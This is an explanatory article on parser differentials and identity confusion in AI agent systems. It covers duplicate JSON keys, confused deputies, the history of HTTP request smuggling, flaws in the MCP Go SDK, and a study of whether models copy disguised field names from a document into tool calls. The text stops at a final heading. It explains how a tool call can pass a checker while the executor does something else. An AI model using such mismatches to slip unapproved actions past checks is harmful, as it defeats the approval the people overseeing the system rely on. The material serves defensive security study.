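# Parser differentials and identity confusion in AI agent systems

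## What are parser differentials and identity confusion?

In an AI agent system, a language model acts through a chain of other programs. These programs turn the model's text into actions such as a room booking, a database query or a payment, and send the outcome back to the model. Each program has to determine independently what an incoming message means and who sent it, and two programs can reach different results.

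A parser differential occurs when two programs accept the same message but read it as different data. Identity confusion occurs when a component is wrong about which person or program it is dealing with, or disagrees with another component about it. Both problems affected web servers, digital certificates and login systems long before AI agents existed. They matter for agents because people put a check at one point in a chain of programs and rely on it to control what a different program does later.

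### The path of a request

Suppose Ana, who works in an office, types a request into an assistant: book room 12 for Thursday at ten. The application in which she types is the client software. It sends her sentence to the model together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The model picks a tool and writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and its arguments:

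`{"name": "book_room", "arguments": {"room": 12, "day": "Thursday", "time": "10:00"}}`

The notation is JSON, a text format of named fields and values that most agent protocols use. The model's call reserves nothing until another program reads it and acts on it.

To do that, the program must parse the call. A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming text or bytes into structured data. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces the several parsers that can handle a tool call. The model provider's server turns the model's output into a tool-call object, though some providers pass the arguments on as raw text, which later components have to parse again. A gateway, a program that routes, translates or filters messages between clients and servers, may convert the call from one provider's format to another's by reading it and writing it out again. The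 client software parses the arguments, looks up the tool and often compares the arguments with the schema. Each program may use a different parsing library.

A checker then decides whether the request may proceed, and usually logs its decision. The checker may be a permission rule in the client software, a policy filter in a gateway, a scanner that looks for confidential data in outgoing calls, or Ana herself answering a confirmation prompt. In the example, it reads the room number and compares it with the rooms that Ana's department may use. If it approves the request, the call goes to the tool server, where a component called the executor carries it out. The executor decodes the arguments again, puts the values into a query to the building's reservation system, and returns a line of text. The client software passes that line to the model, which tells Ana that she has room 12.

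Two protocols standardise much of this traffic. Anthropic introduced one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic says ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. MCP calls the AI application a host, and the host runs one client for every server it uses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and handles the user's authorization decisions, while a server receives only the context it needs and never the whole conversation. The booking server therefore receives the call but not Ana's sentence, and cannot detect a difference between them. A person might notice one, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a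 call. A gateway may read less than the server does, because Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) has clients repeat the operation's name in a header outside the JSON, which lets a gateway route the message without opening it.

Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) describe how a client agent formulates a task and a remote agent works on it and returns the finished output. The remote agent advertises itself in an agent card, a JSON document that describes what it can do and how to reach it. If Ana's assistant hands a whole business trip to a travel company's agent, the task then passes through another series of programs, which Ana's employer neither wrote nor chose.

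The components also have to establish who Ana is, which is authentication, and what she may do, which is authorization. Authentication typically relies on a password, a certificate or a signed token. A system can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a server may correctly verify that a message comes from Ana's assistant but be unable to tell whether Ana may use the boardroom. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency counts both, along with input validation, as necessary protection wherever MCP is used, but warns that established defences do not adequately cover the risks that agents add. TechInformed reports that the agency's list of weaknesses includes "inconsistent implementation behavior", which allows parser differentials to arise.

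### Parser differentials

Suppose now that Ana changes her mind and asks for room 40. Her client software has an untidy habit: it adds the new value to the call and forgets to delete the old one. The arguments that leave her machine look like this:

`{"room": 12, "day": "Thursday", "time": "10:00", "room": 40}`

The checker's parser keeps the first value it finds for a name, so the checker reads room 12, which Ana's department may use, and approves the booking. The booking program's parser keeps the last value, so it reserves room 40, the boardroom, which Ana's department may not use. Nobody meant any harm and neither program malfunctioned, but the checker's log shows an approved booking of room 12.

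The text is valid JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017) states only that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. Bray warned that software behaves unpredictably when it receives repeated names. Many parsers report only the last name/value pair, some report an error, and some return every pair and let the calling program choose. Others keep the first, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out.

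JSON's maintainers have long known about this gap. Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, complained that some JavaScript programmers had taken SHOULD to mean "DON'T HAVE TO". Crockford, who devised the format, thought it was too late for a MUST, so he suggested that a parser should reject a repeated name and that one that doesn't must keep the last value. The 2017 standard includes neither part of that rule. ECMA-404, a parallel standard for JSON, neither requires nor recommends unique names. Someone reported the mismatch between the two standards in October 2025, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) shows that the standards body rejected the report the next day.

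What a repeated field leads to depends on how the two programs pair up.

| Checker | Booking program | Outcome for Ana's call |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the first value | keeps the last value | The checker approves room 12; the program reserves room 40 |
| keeps the first value | keeps the first value | The checker approves room 12; the program reserves room 12 |
| keeps the last value | keeps the last value | The checker refuses room 40 |
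| keeps the last value | keeps the first value | The checker refuses room 40, though the program would have reserved room 12 |
| keeps the first value | rejects repeated names | The checker approves room 12; the program returns an error |
| rejects repeated names | any | The checker returns an error |

Only one pairing gives Ana a room that nobody approved. If either program rejects the text, she gets no room, but there is no unapproved booking. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz exclude such cases from their study when the only effect is denial of service. They also exclude bugs in a parser that the checker and the executor share. If both programs used a faulty library that turned 12 into 21, the checker would evaluate room 21 and the booking program would reserve room 21, so the check would still cover the action.

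The line between a parser differential and an ordinary bug is not always clean, because a bug in one parser can make it disagree with another. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, gives an example from Android, which had two parsers for app packages, one in Java to verify a package and one in C++ to extract its files. The Java parser read a certain length as a number that could be negative, so a very large length became negative and the verifier looked for the data in the wrong place. The phone could then verify one set of bytes and extract another. Only the verifier had the bug, but the harm also depended on the extractor reading the length correctly. Besides programming errors, the survey's causes include specifications that allow two readings, parsers that disagree about where a field ends, and programs that differ in how they convert data to a canonical form,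 a single agreed way of writing it.

Ali and Smith first define a parser differential as a case where two parsers accept the same input but build different parse trees, which represent how the parts of a text fit together hierarchically. They then loosen this definition because the input was invalid in several of their cases. Both parsers were more lenient than the specification, but in different ways.

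The term "parse tree differential" belongs to language-theoretic security, a line of research that treats a program's inputs as a formal language with a grammar. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina set out the idea in a 2011 technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*; the usual reference is the 2013 paper of the same title by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues. Their method gives the same input to two implementations of one specification, both in the same state, and lists the differences between the resulting parse trees. Each difference points to a possible ambiguity in the specification or mistake in the code. They also showed that if a sender encodes a meaning *M* as *E*(*M*) and the receiver applies its decoder *D*, trouble is possible wherever *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*. For a checker and an executor that receive the same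 bytes *b* and decode them with *D*₁ and *D*₂, the corresponding condition is *D*₁(*b*) ≠ *D*₂(*b*).

The method came out of slightly earlier work on X.509, the format of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman had found that a browser could read a different site name from a certificate than the authority that signed it did, so a certificate signed for one site could make the browser trust another. In a mailing-list message, *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, Sassaman (2011) called the method the paper's key contribution, more important than the flaws, most of which the affected parties had fixed before the public talk in 2009. Ali and Smith found a case from 2000, before the phenomenon had a name, in software for online shops.

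Language theory also explains why it is hard to prove that parsers agree. Once grammars pass a certain level of complexity, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them describe the same set of texts. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that designers should keep message formats below that level, and O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, applied this advice to messages between agents. But the advice would not prevent the mismatch in Ana's booking. JSON's grammar is simple enough to prove that her two programs accept exactly the same texts. The programs differ in the next step, when each turns a list of pairs into a table with a single value per name. Two programs can therefore agree on what counts as valid JSON and still reserve different rooms. The example is plausible, since most pairs disagreed on some inputs when Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz fed identical bytes to 17 parser and validator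 configurations.

### Identity confusion and the confused deputy

A call can specify the room clearly and still leave components disagreeing about who made the request. Suppose Ana and her colleague Bo use the same assistant, and a gateway sends both their requests to the booking server over one connection. The server looks up the caller when the connection opens, finds Ana, and treats everything that follows as hers. Bo's meeting goes into Ana's calendar, under Ana's permissions. The gateway distinguished Bo from Ana but the server didn't, so they disagreed about the principal, which is the person, organisation or program in whose name a request is made.

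The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes one reason for this mistake, because each request is now self-contained and a server has no session from which to remember a caller. A server can still misidentify a caller in other ways, and a client can also be wrong about a server. For example, MCP tool names need only be unique within one server, so a client connected to two servers may find a tool called "search" on each.

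The confused deputy is an older, closely related problem in which a program is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988) introduced it in *The Confused Deputy* with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could store statistics on how people used the language. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

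Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both designates a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

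Nobody at Tymshare had mistaken one party for another, so a deputy can be confused even when every identity in the system is correct. Suppose the booking server in Ana's office holds one credential for the building's reservation system, and that credential is good for every booking. Bo asks the assistant to cancel a meeting that belongs to Ana. The server correctly authenticates Bo, and the reservation system correctly authenticates the server, which may cancel any booking. Ana's meeting is cancelled because no component checked whether Bo may cancel it. In practice, identity confusion and the confused deputy problem often occur together, because a server that mistakes Bo for Ana will also let him use her permissions.

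### One decision, two views

In the boardroom booking, the misfiled meeting and the lost bills, the decision to allow a request relied on one component's view of it, and the action relied on another's. A request has three parts: who is asking, what they want done, and what they want it done to. The checker might read a request as "Ana, book, room 12" and approve it, while the executor reads the same request as "Ana, book, room 40" and books room 40. In a parser differential, the two views differ about the action or its object, and in identity confusion they differ about who is asking. At Tymshare, for example, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but the compiler was writing on the customer's behalf.

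The checker reads a message *m* as *c*(*m*), and the executor reads it as *e*(*m*). The check establishes that the rules allow *c*(*m*), and the system then does *e*(*m*). The approval also covers *e*(*m*) if the two readings are equal or differ only in something the rules ignore, such as a meeting's title, but neither program guarantees this by itself.

This is why tests of a single component find nothing. Ana's checker keeps the first value and the booking program keeps the last, both as documented, so an engineer who examines either one alone will see it working correctly. As Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note, the two are often written in different languages and maintained by different teams, so comparing them may be nobody's job. Hardy ran into the same difficulty when he tried to say what was wrong with the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author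 finished it. It became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler a new permission, and to foresee that, an engineer would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Everyday use also hides the problem. Sassaman and colleagues describe different implementations of one protocol as "mutually intelligible dialects", which interoperate on ordinary messages while their differences go unnoticed. A year of correct bookings would be little evidence that Ana's checker and her booking program agree on a repeated field, because no call in that year may have contained one.

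## What did HTTP request smuggling show about chains of programs?

HTTP request smuggling has one of the longest public records of any parser differential. It happens when two web servers disagree about where one user's request ends and the next begins, so the second server reads part of one user's request as the start of another's. Researchers described the problem in 2005 and were still finding new cases in 2026. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz named the agent attack they study, tool-call smuggling, after HTTP request smuggling.

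### Where one request ends

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other clients use to request pages and data from web servers. On a large website, a front-end server (or reverse proxy) usually receives the requests and passes them to a back-end server, which produces the responses. The front end may also keep copies of popular pages in a cache or block suspicious traffic. Opening a new connection to the back end for every visitor would be slow, so the front end often sends many visitors' requests over one connection, one after another.

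In HTTP/1.1, no marker separates these requests, so the back end has to calculate the length of each one and start reading the next at the following byte. A request begins with headers, which are lines of named fields, followed by a blank line. A body may come next, such as the contents of a form, and the sender can state its length in two ways. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes. The Transfer-Encoding header can indicate instead that the body comes in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end. Chunks are useful when the sender doesn't know the total length in advance. The word "boardroom" can be sent as one body of 9 bytes, or as a chunk of 5 bytes and a chunk of 4.

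Problems arise when a request carries both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header. The standard gives Transfer-Encoding priority, but this rule resolves the conflict only if both servers recognise that header. If it is malformed, a strict server may ignore it and use Content-Length, while a more lenient one accepts it. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) describes a proxy that ignores the malformed header and forwards what it takes to be one request, which the server behind it reads as two.

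Suppose the front end measures the body of Ana's request at 90 bytes and the back end measures it at 50. The front end forwards all 90 bytes as part of her request. The back end stops after 50 and treats the remaining 40 as the start of the next request. If Bo's request comes next, the back end joins Ana's leftover bytes to it and acts on a combined request that neither of them sent. If the combined request includes Bo's login details, the disagreement about length leads the back end to carry out Ana's instructions as if Bo had sent them.

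### From 2005 to the revival of 2019

Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin described the problem in *HTTP Request Smuggling* (2005), a paper for the security company Watchfire. They demonstrated it with a cache, a firewall and an ordinary proxy in front of a web server. A cache can store the wrong page under an address, and a firewall can let through a request that it parsed as part of another request's body. They warned of "a good chance" of the flaw wherever more than one program parses a request. In the abstract, which Segal (2005) posted in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, they attributed the flaw more narrowly to one server's or device's failure to handle malformed requests properly.

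Vendors could act on the narrower diagnosis by patching one product at a time. Henrik Nordstrom, a developer of the open-source cache Squid, described the problem as manageable in a message to its mailing list that August, *Re: whitepaper on HTTP request smuggling* (2005). He said that the patches made Squid safe, along with any "parent" caches to which it forwarded requests. "Child" caches, which send their requests to Squid, might still be at risk. Patching one program therefore did not settle how connected programs would interpret the same bytes.

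According to *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (Klein, 2020), little happened for almost a decade. Régis Leroy returned to the subject in 2015 and 2016, and James Kettle brought it wide attention in 2019. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes the website-testing tool Burp Suite. His *HTTP Desync Attacks* reported more than $70,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. One of his targets was PayPal's login page. He noted that an odd reading does no harm if both servers share it, which was also true of Ana's repeated field.

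### Testing servers against each other

Kettle looked for disagreements on live websites, with their owners' permission. In the laboratory, researchers could search more systematically by differential testing, which works on the same principle as Sassaman and colleagues' comparison of parse trees. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, because any difference between the programs is worth investigating. They can also use software to generate inputs that nobody would think to write by hand.

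Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues at Northeastern University and the content-delivery company Akamai built such a generator, *T-Reqs* (2021). It generates valid HTTP requests from a grammar, makes small changes to them, and sends each altered request to two servers, comparing the responses for signs that the servers read it differently. Earlier work had concentrated on the two length headers, but T-Reqs altered every part of a request. The team tested ten popular proxy and server products in pairs. Team member Kaan Onarlioglu of Akamai told The Daily Swig, PortSwigger's news site, that they had found a "laundry list" of new vulnerabilities and that several vendors had begun to use the tool in their own testing.

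Onarlioglu said that "secure components do not necessarily make a secure system." The paper went further than Watchfire's abstract by attributing the flaw to the combination of servers rather than to any one of them.

T-Reqs could test any part of the input, but it detected problems only by comparing the bodies of the requests that servers forwarded. It also did not track which inputs reached unusual code inside a server. In *Gudifu*, Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024) addressed both limits in tests of six widely used proxies in their default settings. They compiled each proxy to report which parts of its code an input exercised, and their tool favoured inputs that reached new parts. A simple server behind each proxy recorded what the proxy forwarded. The team listed every change each proxy made to a request, discarded the changes that all the proxies made, and grouped the rest by which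 proxies made them. They then examined the groups by hand, smallest first. Gudifu found significantly more disagreements than T-Reqs in the same set-up, and some of them led to practical attacks, including ways around access controls.

Both tools monitored what a proxy forwards. Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) objected in *The HTTP Garden* that the most significant anomalies occur in origin servers, which come last in the chain, and that testing the programs in front of them can't detect every flaw. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2025) added the servers' responses to the comparison in *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, since a front end must also find where each response ends. They tested 19 HTTP implementations and found 17 new vulnerabilities of this kind.

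### How HTTP/2 removes the ambiguity, and how translation restores it

HTTP/2, introduced in 2015, divides each message into frames, and every frame has its length in a fixed position. The receiver doesn't have to search the text for a boundary or choose between two headers. Each request also has its own numbered stream, so frames from different requests can share a connection without getting mixed up. A sender may still include a Content-Length header, but it has to match the total length of the body data in the frames, and HTTP/2 forbids the chunked encoding used in HTTP/1.1.

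These guarantees apply only while a request stays in HTTP/2. Many front ends use HTTP/2 with the browser and then rewrite each request as HTTP/1.1 for the back end, a practice known as downgrading. The rewritten request needs one of the old length headers. Kettle's 2021 paper *HTTP/2: The Sequel is Always Worse* examined this step, starting with Netflix, whose front end downgraded requests. If a front end copies the sender's Content-Length without checking it against the frames, the back end must rely on that number while the front end has used the frames, so the two can again disagree about the request's length. Kettle later described downgrading as more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 from end to end, because it adds another way to specify the length.

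In *FRAMESHIFTER* (2022), Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues tested the conversion of HTTP/2 requests to HTTP/1.1. They counted a conversion as normal if one HTTP/2 stream produced exactly one HTTP/1.1 request and the stated length matched the body. Over 69 hours they sent about 9.3 million altered inputs to 12 products, four of them content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve other companies' websites from many locations. They found many abnormal conversions, some of which allowed request smuggling and others denial of service.

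Browsers had adopted HTTP/2 much faster than the servers behind the front ends had. The same paper cites a 2020 measurement in which 64% of requests used HTTP/2. Of the ten most popular reverse proxies, only one could use HTTP/2 to connect to the back end, and its makers had left that option off by default. Some developers saw no speed gain over such a short connection, and existing firewalls could read only the older format.

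### The argument for abandoning HTTP/1.1

In August 2025 Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*, argued that six years of repairs had hidden the problem without solving it. Many firewalls now recognise the standard test for request smuggling and block it, so a site can pass the test and still have the flaw. He conceded that every attack in the paper exploited a mistake in some implementation, but he criticised the protocol for separating requests so weakly that very small mistakes have severe consequences.

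Kettle's largest case began by accident, when another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, was testing one website and found that he was affecting visitors to unrelated sites, including banks. The mismatch in parsing was inside the network of Cloudflare, the CDN that carried traffic for all those sites. Kettle inferred that Cloudflare sometimes rewrote HTTP/2 requests as HTTP/1.1 for internal use and then back into HTTP/2. The flaw exposed more than 24 million websites. Cloudflare fixed it within hours, published an account and paid $7,000.

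Most of the bounties, though, came from flaws in how servers handled Expect, a little-used header that lets a client ask permission before sending a body. Both servers then have to keep track of whether a body is still to come. Kettle had tried this header in 2022 and found nothing. In 2025 he and a team of bounty hunters found flaws related to it at T-Mobile, GitLab, Netlify and Akamai. The Akamai flaw (CVE-2025-32094) was in the company's own network but affected its customers' sites. It earned 74 bounties totaling $221,000, nearly two thirds of the roughly $350,000 earned by the whole project.

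The vendors' responses varied. Akamai, whose researcher had helped to write T-Reqs, quickly gave some customers a temporary fix but took 65 days to resolve the flaw fully. Netlify replied that websites using its service were "out of scope" for its bounty programme. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already knew that its load balancer and Microsoft's web server parsed some requests differently. It kept the default to avoid breaking old clients that send malformed requests, though customers can switch on stricter settings. Two employees of F5, which sells proxies, responded with an article telling customers that the company protected them, *HTTP/1.1's Limitations* (Golubenko and Greenberg, 2025).

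The bounties show that the flaws were real and that companies took them seriously, but they don't measure how often criminals exploited them. Kettle's proposal is narrower than his title. He would replace HTTP/1.1 only between the front end and the back end. Browsers could keep using it to reach the front end, since different users rarely share those connections. He answers the objection that old HTTP/1.1 software has had longer to mature by saying that defences against smuggling are about as mature as defences against buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, were in 2002. He admits that HTTP/2 is more complex and has had its own flaws, mostly ones that let an attacker overload a server. By his count, six vendors, including Google Cloud and F5, supported HTTP/2 to the back end in August 2025, while nginx, Akamai, Amazon's CloudFront and Fastly did not.

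### The same failure in a database and in email

Parsers can also disagree within a single product, and about things other than message length. CouchDB, a database from the Apache Software Foundation, contained two JSON parsers, one in JavaScript and one in Erlang. When someone saved a user account, JavaScript code checked the document to make sure that ordinary users were not giving themselves roles such as administrator. Erlang code later read the same document to decide what the user could do. If the field for roles appeared twice, the JavaScript code used the last copy and the Erlang code used the first, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. The project published the flaw as CVE-2017-12635 in November 2017 and released fixed versions. This pairing is the reverse of the one in Ana's office, and it was no safer, because whoever writes the document also chooses the order of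 the fields.

In email, programs can also disagree about who sent a message. A message can carry a sender's address in several places, and one program verifies the sender while another displays a name to the reader. In *Composition Kills* (2020), Jianjun Chen, Vern Paxson and Jian Jiang looked for cases where these programs took the sender from different places or parsed the same address differently. They identified 18 types of attack and tried them on 10 popular email providers and 19 mail programs, all of which were vulnerable to some. A reader could see a trusted sender's name on a message when a different sender had been verified.

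### Why repairs did not end the problem

HTTP implementations disagree partly because receivers are lenient. Kallus and colleagues point out that HTTP's standards mostly bind the sender and leave the receiver considerable freedom in handling a malformed message. They found differences between nearly every pair of implementations they compared. The standard explicitly allows some of these differences. For example, a header line should end with two control characters, but a receiver may accept the second one alone, so two compliant servers can disagree about where the headers end. Each such allowance helps some old client, and AWS's decision shows why a vendor hesitates to withdraw one. The allowances therefore accumulate, and a server that accepts more than its neighbour will sometimes act on input that the neighbour ignored.

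Every added program also adds another interpretation of the request. Three programs that handle the same bytes form three pairs that might disagree, and six form fifteen. Not every pair matters, since a proxy that rewrites a request in a clean form protects the programs behind it. But rewriting can also introduce errors, as FRAMESHIFTER found. A company that adds a firewall or gateway for agent traffic adds another parser to the chain, and it then relies on a supplier's parsing code, which it can't inspect. One parsing disagreement inside Akamai exposed customers who had made no mistake on their own servers.

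Each repair fixes only one product. Squid's developer thought it was safe in 2005, but it was among the programs with newly assigned vulnerability numbers in the 2025 study by Mu and colleagues. FRAMESHIFTER and Gudifu were both tested on Apache Traffic Server, which appeared again in PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), along with Citrix NetScaler and products from BeyondTrust. For that project, Kettle built an AI system that read 138 technical specifications and generated 30,000 candidate attacks. It tested them on sites that permitted such work and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems. Some of its discoveries depended on Kettle choosing which findings to pursue, but the system could also go from idea to confirmed flaw without him.

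The public vulnerability database GCVE lists 710 records under *Inconsistent Interpretation of HTTP Requests*, the formal name for this class of weakness. The number is only a rough guide, because some records concern other faults, such as a cache that stored pages wrongly. The database still receives new records, including one for Citrix NetScaler in September 2026.

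## Do the parts of an agent system read the same tool call alike?

Many developers of MCP clients and servers parse messages with an official software development kit (SDK), a library that turns incoming text into data their code can use. MCP has official SDKs for ten programming languages, so a client and its server may use different parsers. In February 2026, the maintainers of the Go SDK disclosed that it matched field names too loosely.

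### Two flaws in the Go kit

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard for requests and replies in JSON that fixes the exact names of fields. The Go SDK parsed these messages with Go's standard JSON library, which ignores case when matching field names, so it would accept "Method" for "method". The official TypeScript and Python SDKs are case-sensitive and would reject the same message, according to OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026). A filter that checks for a field by its exact name could therefore miss a differently capitalized version and pass the message to a Go server that accepts it.

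Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported this flaw, CVE-2026-27896. In version 1.3.1, the maintainers replaced the standard library with another Go parser, segmentio/encoding, which respects letter case. Three weeks later they published a second advisory, GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj. The new parser ignored a null character (an invisible character with the code zero) at the end of a field name, so it treated two different names as the same field and kept the last value. OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026) records that Lacerenza also found this flaw and that version 1.4.1 of the kit fixed it.

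The new parser also changed which programs the kit agreed with. Before version 1.3.1, the kit and any checker that used Go's standard library both ignored letter case. From that version on, the kit agreed with its TypeScript and Python counterparts but disagreed with that checker, even though the checker had not changed. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz conclude that a fix can move a disagreement without ending it. They privately reported three deployed products in which the check and the action still treat letter case differently. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a related parser differential in Envoy AI Gateway.

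Estimates of the letter-case flaw's severity vary. On CVSS, the usual scale from 0 to 10, GitHub rated it 7.0, as shown in the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*. The software company Red Hat rated it 7.2, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) gives 9.1, which counts as critical. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) lists a revised score of 7.5 from April. The scorers used two versions of the scale, but they also disagreed about where the harm falls. GitHub assumed serious harm to systems connected to the kit and none to the kit itself, which suits a parser differential. GitLab assumed serious harm to the kit. The null-character flaw works in much the same way as the letter-case flaw, but its score of 8.2 is based mostly on harm to the kit.

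There is little sign that anyone has exploited the letter-case flaw. MITRE's record of the flaw (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. In the spring, OpenCVE put the estimated probability of exploitation below 1% and noted that the flaw was not on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities. These entries are months old, and an attack of this kind could escape notice because the filter's log would contain nothing unusual. The flaw also reached beyond the kit's direct users. Red Hat lists OpenShift AI and three of its other products as affected.

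### Identical bytes, different calls

An advisory shows only that two particular programs disagreed. To measure how common disagreement is, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used differential testing, as earlier researchers had done with web servers. Their software generated small JSON documents for one tool with three arguments (an action, a path and a count) and sent them to 17 configurations. Twelve were parsers, including Python's and Go's standard libraries, the agent framework LangChain and the server code of two official MCP kits. The other five were validators, which check arguments against a schema. The paper withholds the names of several components, including the two kits, while private reports to their maintainers remain open.

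Each program ran its normal code and returned either an error or the call as parsed. The test software converted each call to a canonical form, so differences in spacing or field order did not count. Two programs disagreed if both accepted the input but returned different calls, and split if only one accepted it.

The researchers compared 55 pairs of deployed parsers and found no disagreements on ordinary inputs. They then tried 22 inputs with unusual field names: seven repeated a name exactly, 11 changed its letter case and four added a null character. Of the 55 pairs, 43 (78%) read at least one of these inputs differently. This percentage doesn't estimate how many agent systems contain a disagreement, because the researchers chose inputs likely to expose differences and the pairs come from only 11 parser configurations, including three settings of one Python library and two versions of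 segmentio/encoding.

Two design choices explain the pattern: which copy of a repeated field counts, as in Ana's request for two rooms, and which spellings count as the same field. Suppose a call contains "Room" where the tool expects "room". Go's standard library fills in the room number, a general-purpose parser returns an object with no "room" in it, and the two MCP kits use the tool's default value if it has one. In the tests, any two implementations from different groups among these three disagreed on all 11 letter-case inputs.

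The programming language did not reliably predict whether two parsers would agree. Go's standard library and the older version of segmentio/encoding, both written in Go, disagreed on the null-character inputs, while the two MCP kits agreed on all 22 inputs. By default, Go's newer JSON library rejects repeated names and matches spelling exactly. When also set to refuse unknown fields, it rejected all 22 inputs.

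The two MCP kits did differ over data types, disagreeing on 21 of the 22 inputs that at least one of them accepted. One kit converted a number in quotation marks into an ordinary number and accepted very large integers, while the other rejected both. The disagreements were less varied than the count suggests, because 20 of the 24 inputs in this group were integers too large for 64 bits.

Another component accepted the large integers but stored them as floating-point numbers and lost their last digits. The usual 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992. If these were customer numbers, a checker and an executor could read the same call as referring to different customers, and neither would report an error.

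JSON lets a sender write characters as numeric codes, and all the parsers agreed on these escaped characters. A filter that searches the raw text without decoding it can still read the same call differently from a parser.

### Missing fields

The most ordinary kind of disagreement arises when a call omits an optional argument that has a default value in the tool's schema. Some programs add the default and others leave the call unchanged, so they can read the same call differently even without odd spelling or an attacker.

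Suppose Ana's booking tool has an optional meeting-length argument that defaults to 60 minutes, and the model leaves it out. The checker fills in the default and approves the booking, because the office allows up to two hours. The booking program doesn't apply the schema's default and treats a missing length as the whole day, so it blocks the room until evening, although Ana wanted only an hour.

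Models often leave out optional arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 1,120 calls to four tools from six commercial models and ran them through the same parsers. When a tool had an optional argument with a default, five of the six models omitted it in all 40 of their calls. OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains a model's output to the schema, always produced complete calls, so omitted arguments no longer caused the parsers to disagree.

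To see how many real tools were open to such differences, the researchers gathered schemas from the 100 most used MCP servers on the Smithery registry and from six official reference servers. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts in different components. For 541 of these, the arguments depended on whether a component had filled in missing values with defaults. For the other 17, validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. Developers write these schemas in JSON Schema, which has several versions that treat some keywords differently, and 99.8% of the tools in the survey did not name a version. MCP's current revision sets a default version for schemas that do not name one.

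The survey compared arguments without running server code, so it can't show how many of the 558 schemas would lead to different actions. If a tool's code uses the same default as its schema, omitting an argument has the same effect as filling in the default. The difference matters only when the code and schema have different defaults, or when a checker applies a rule to a value missing from the call it receives.

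### When a disagreement matters

A disagreement becomes a security problem only if the checker's decision depends on the disputed field and someone can deliver the message intact to both programs. Many clients and frameworks parse a call and write it out again, which removes repeated fields. The operator of a gateway after that step can change the bytes directly. The supplier of a tool influences which fields a call contains by writing the tool's schema. The author of a web page or document has the least control, because their text reaches the call only if the model copies it.

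Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used benchmark tasks and invented data to confirm that some of these disagreements can make a system carry out a call its checker did not approve.

Their tests of the models were more reassuring. They gave ten models a document that asked for unusual text to be copied exactly into a tool call, with 25 trials per model, and saw no model write a repeated or disguised field name into the call itself. The evidence on repeated names is weaker because, for seven of the models, the researchers received the arguments only after another program had parsed or rewritten them, which would already have removed any repeated name. They could read the raw text in 75 of the 250 trials and in 120 more with different wording, and found no repeated name.

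One exception to this result is an argument that contains JSON as plain text, which the tool later parses. When asked to reproduce such text exactly, the models usually copied its repeated and disguised names. Few tools seem to work this way, as only 24 of the 5,778 in the survey mentioned it in their descriptions. MCP does not require models to write clean calls, so a new model or a different provider could behave differently.

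### The reply

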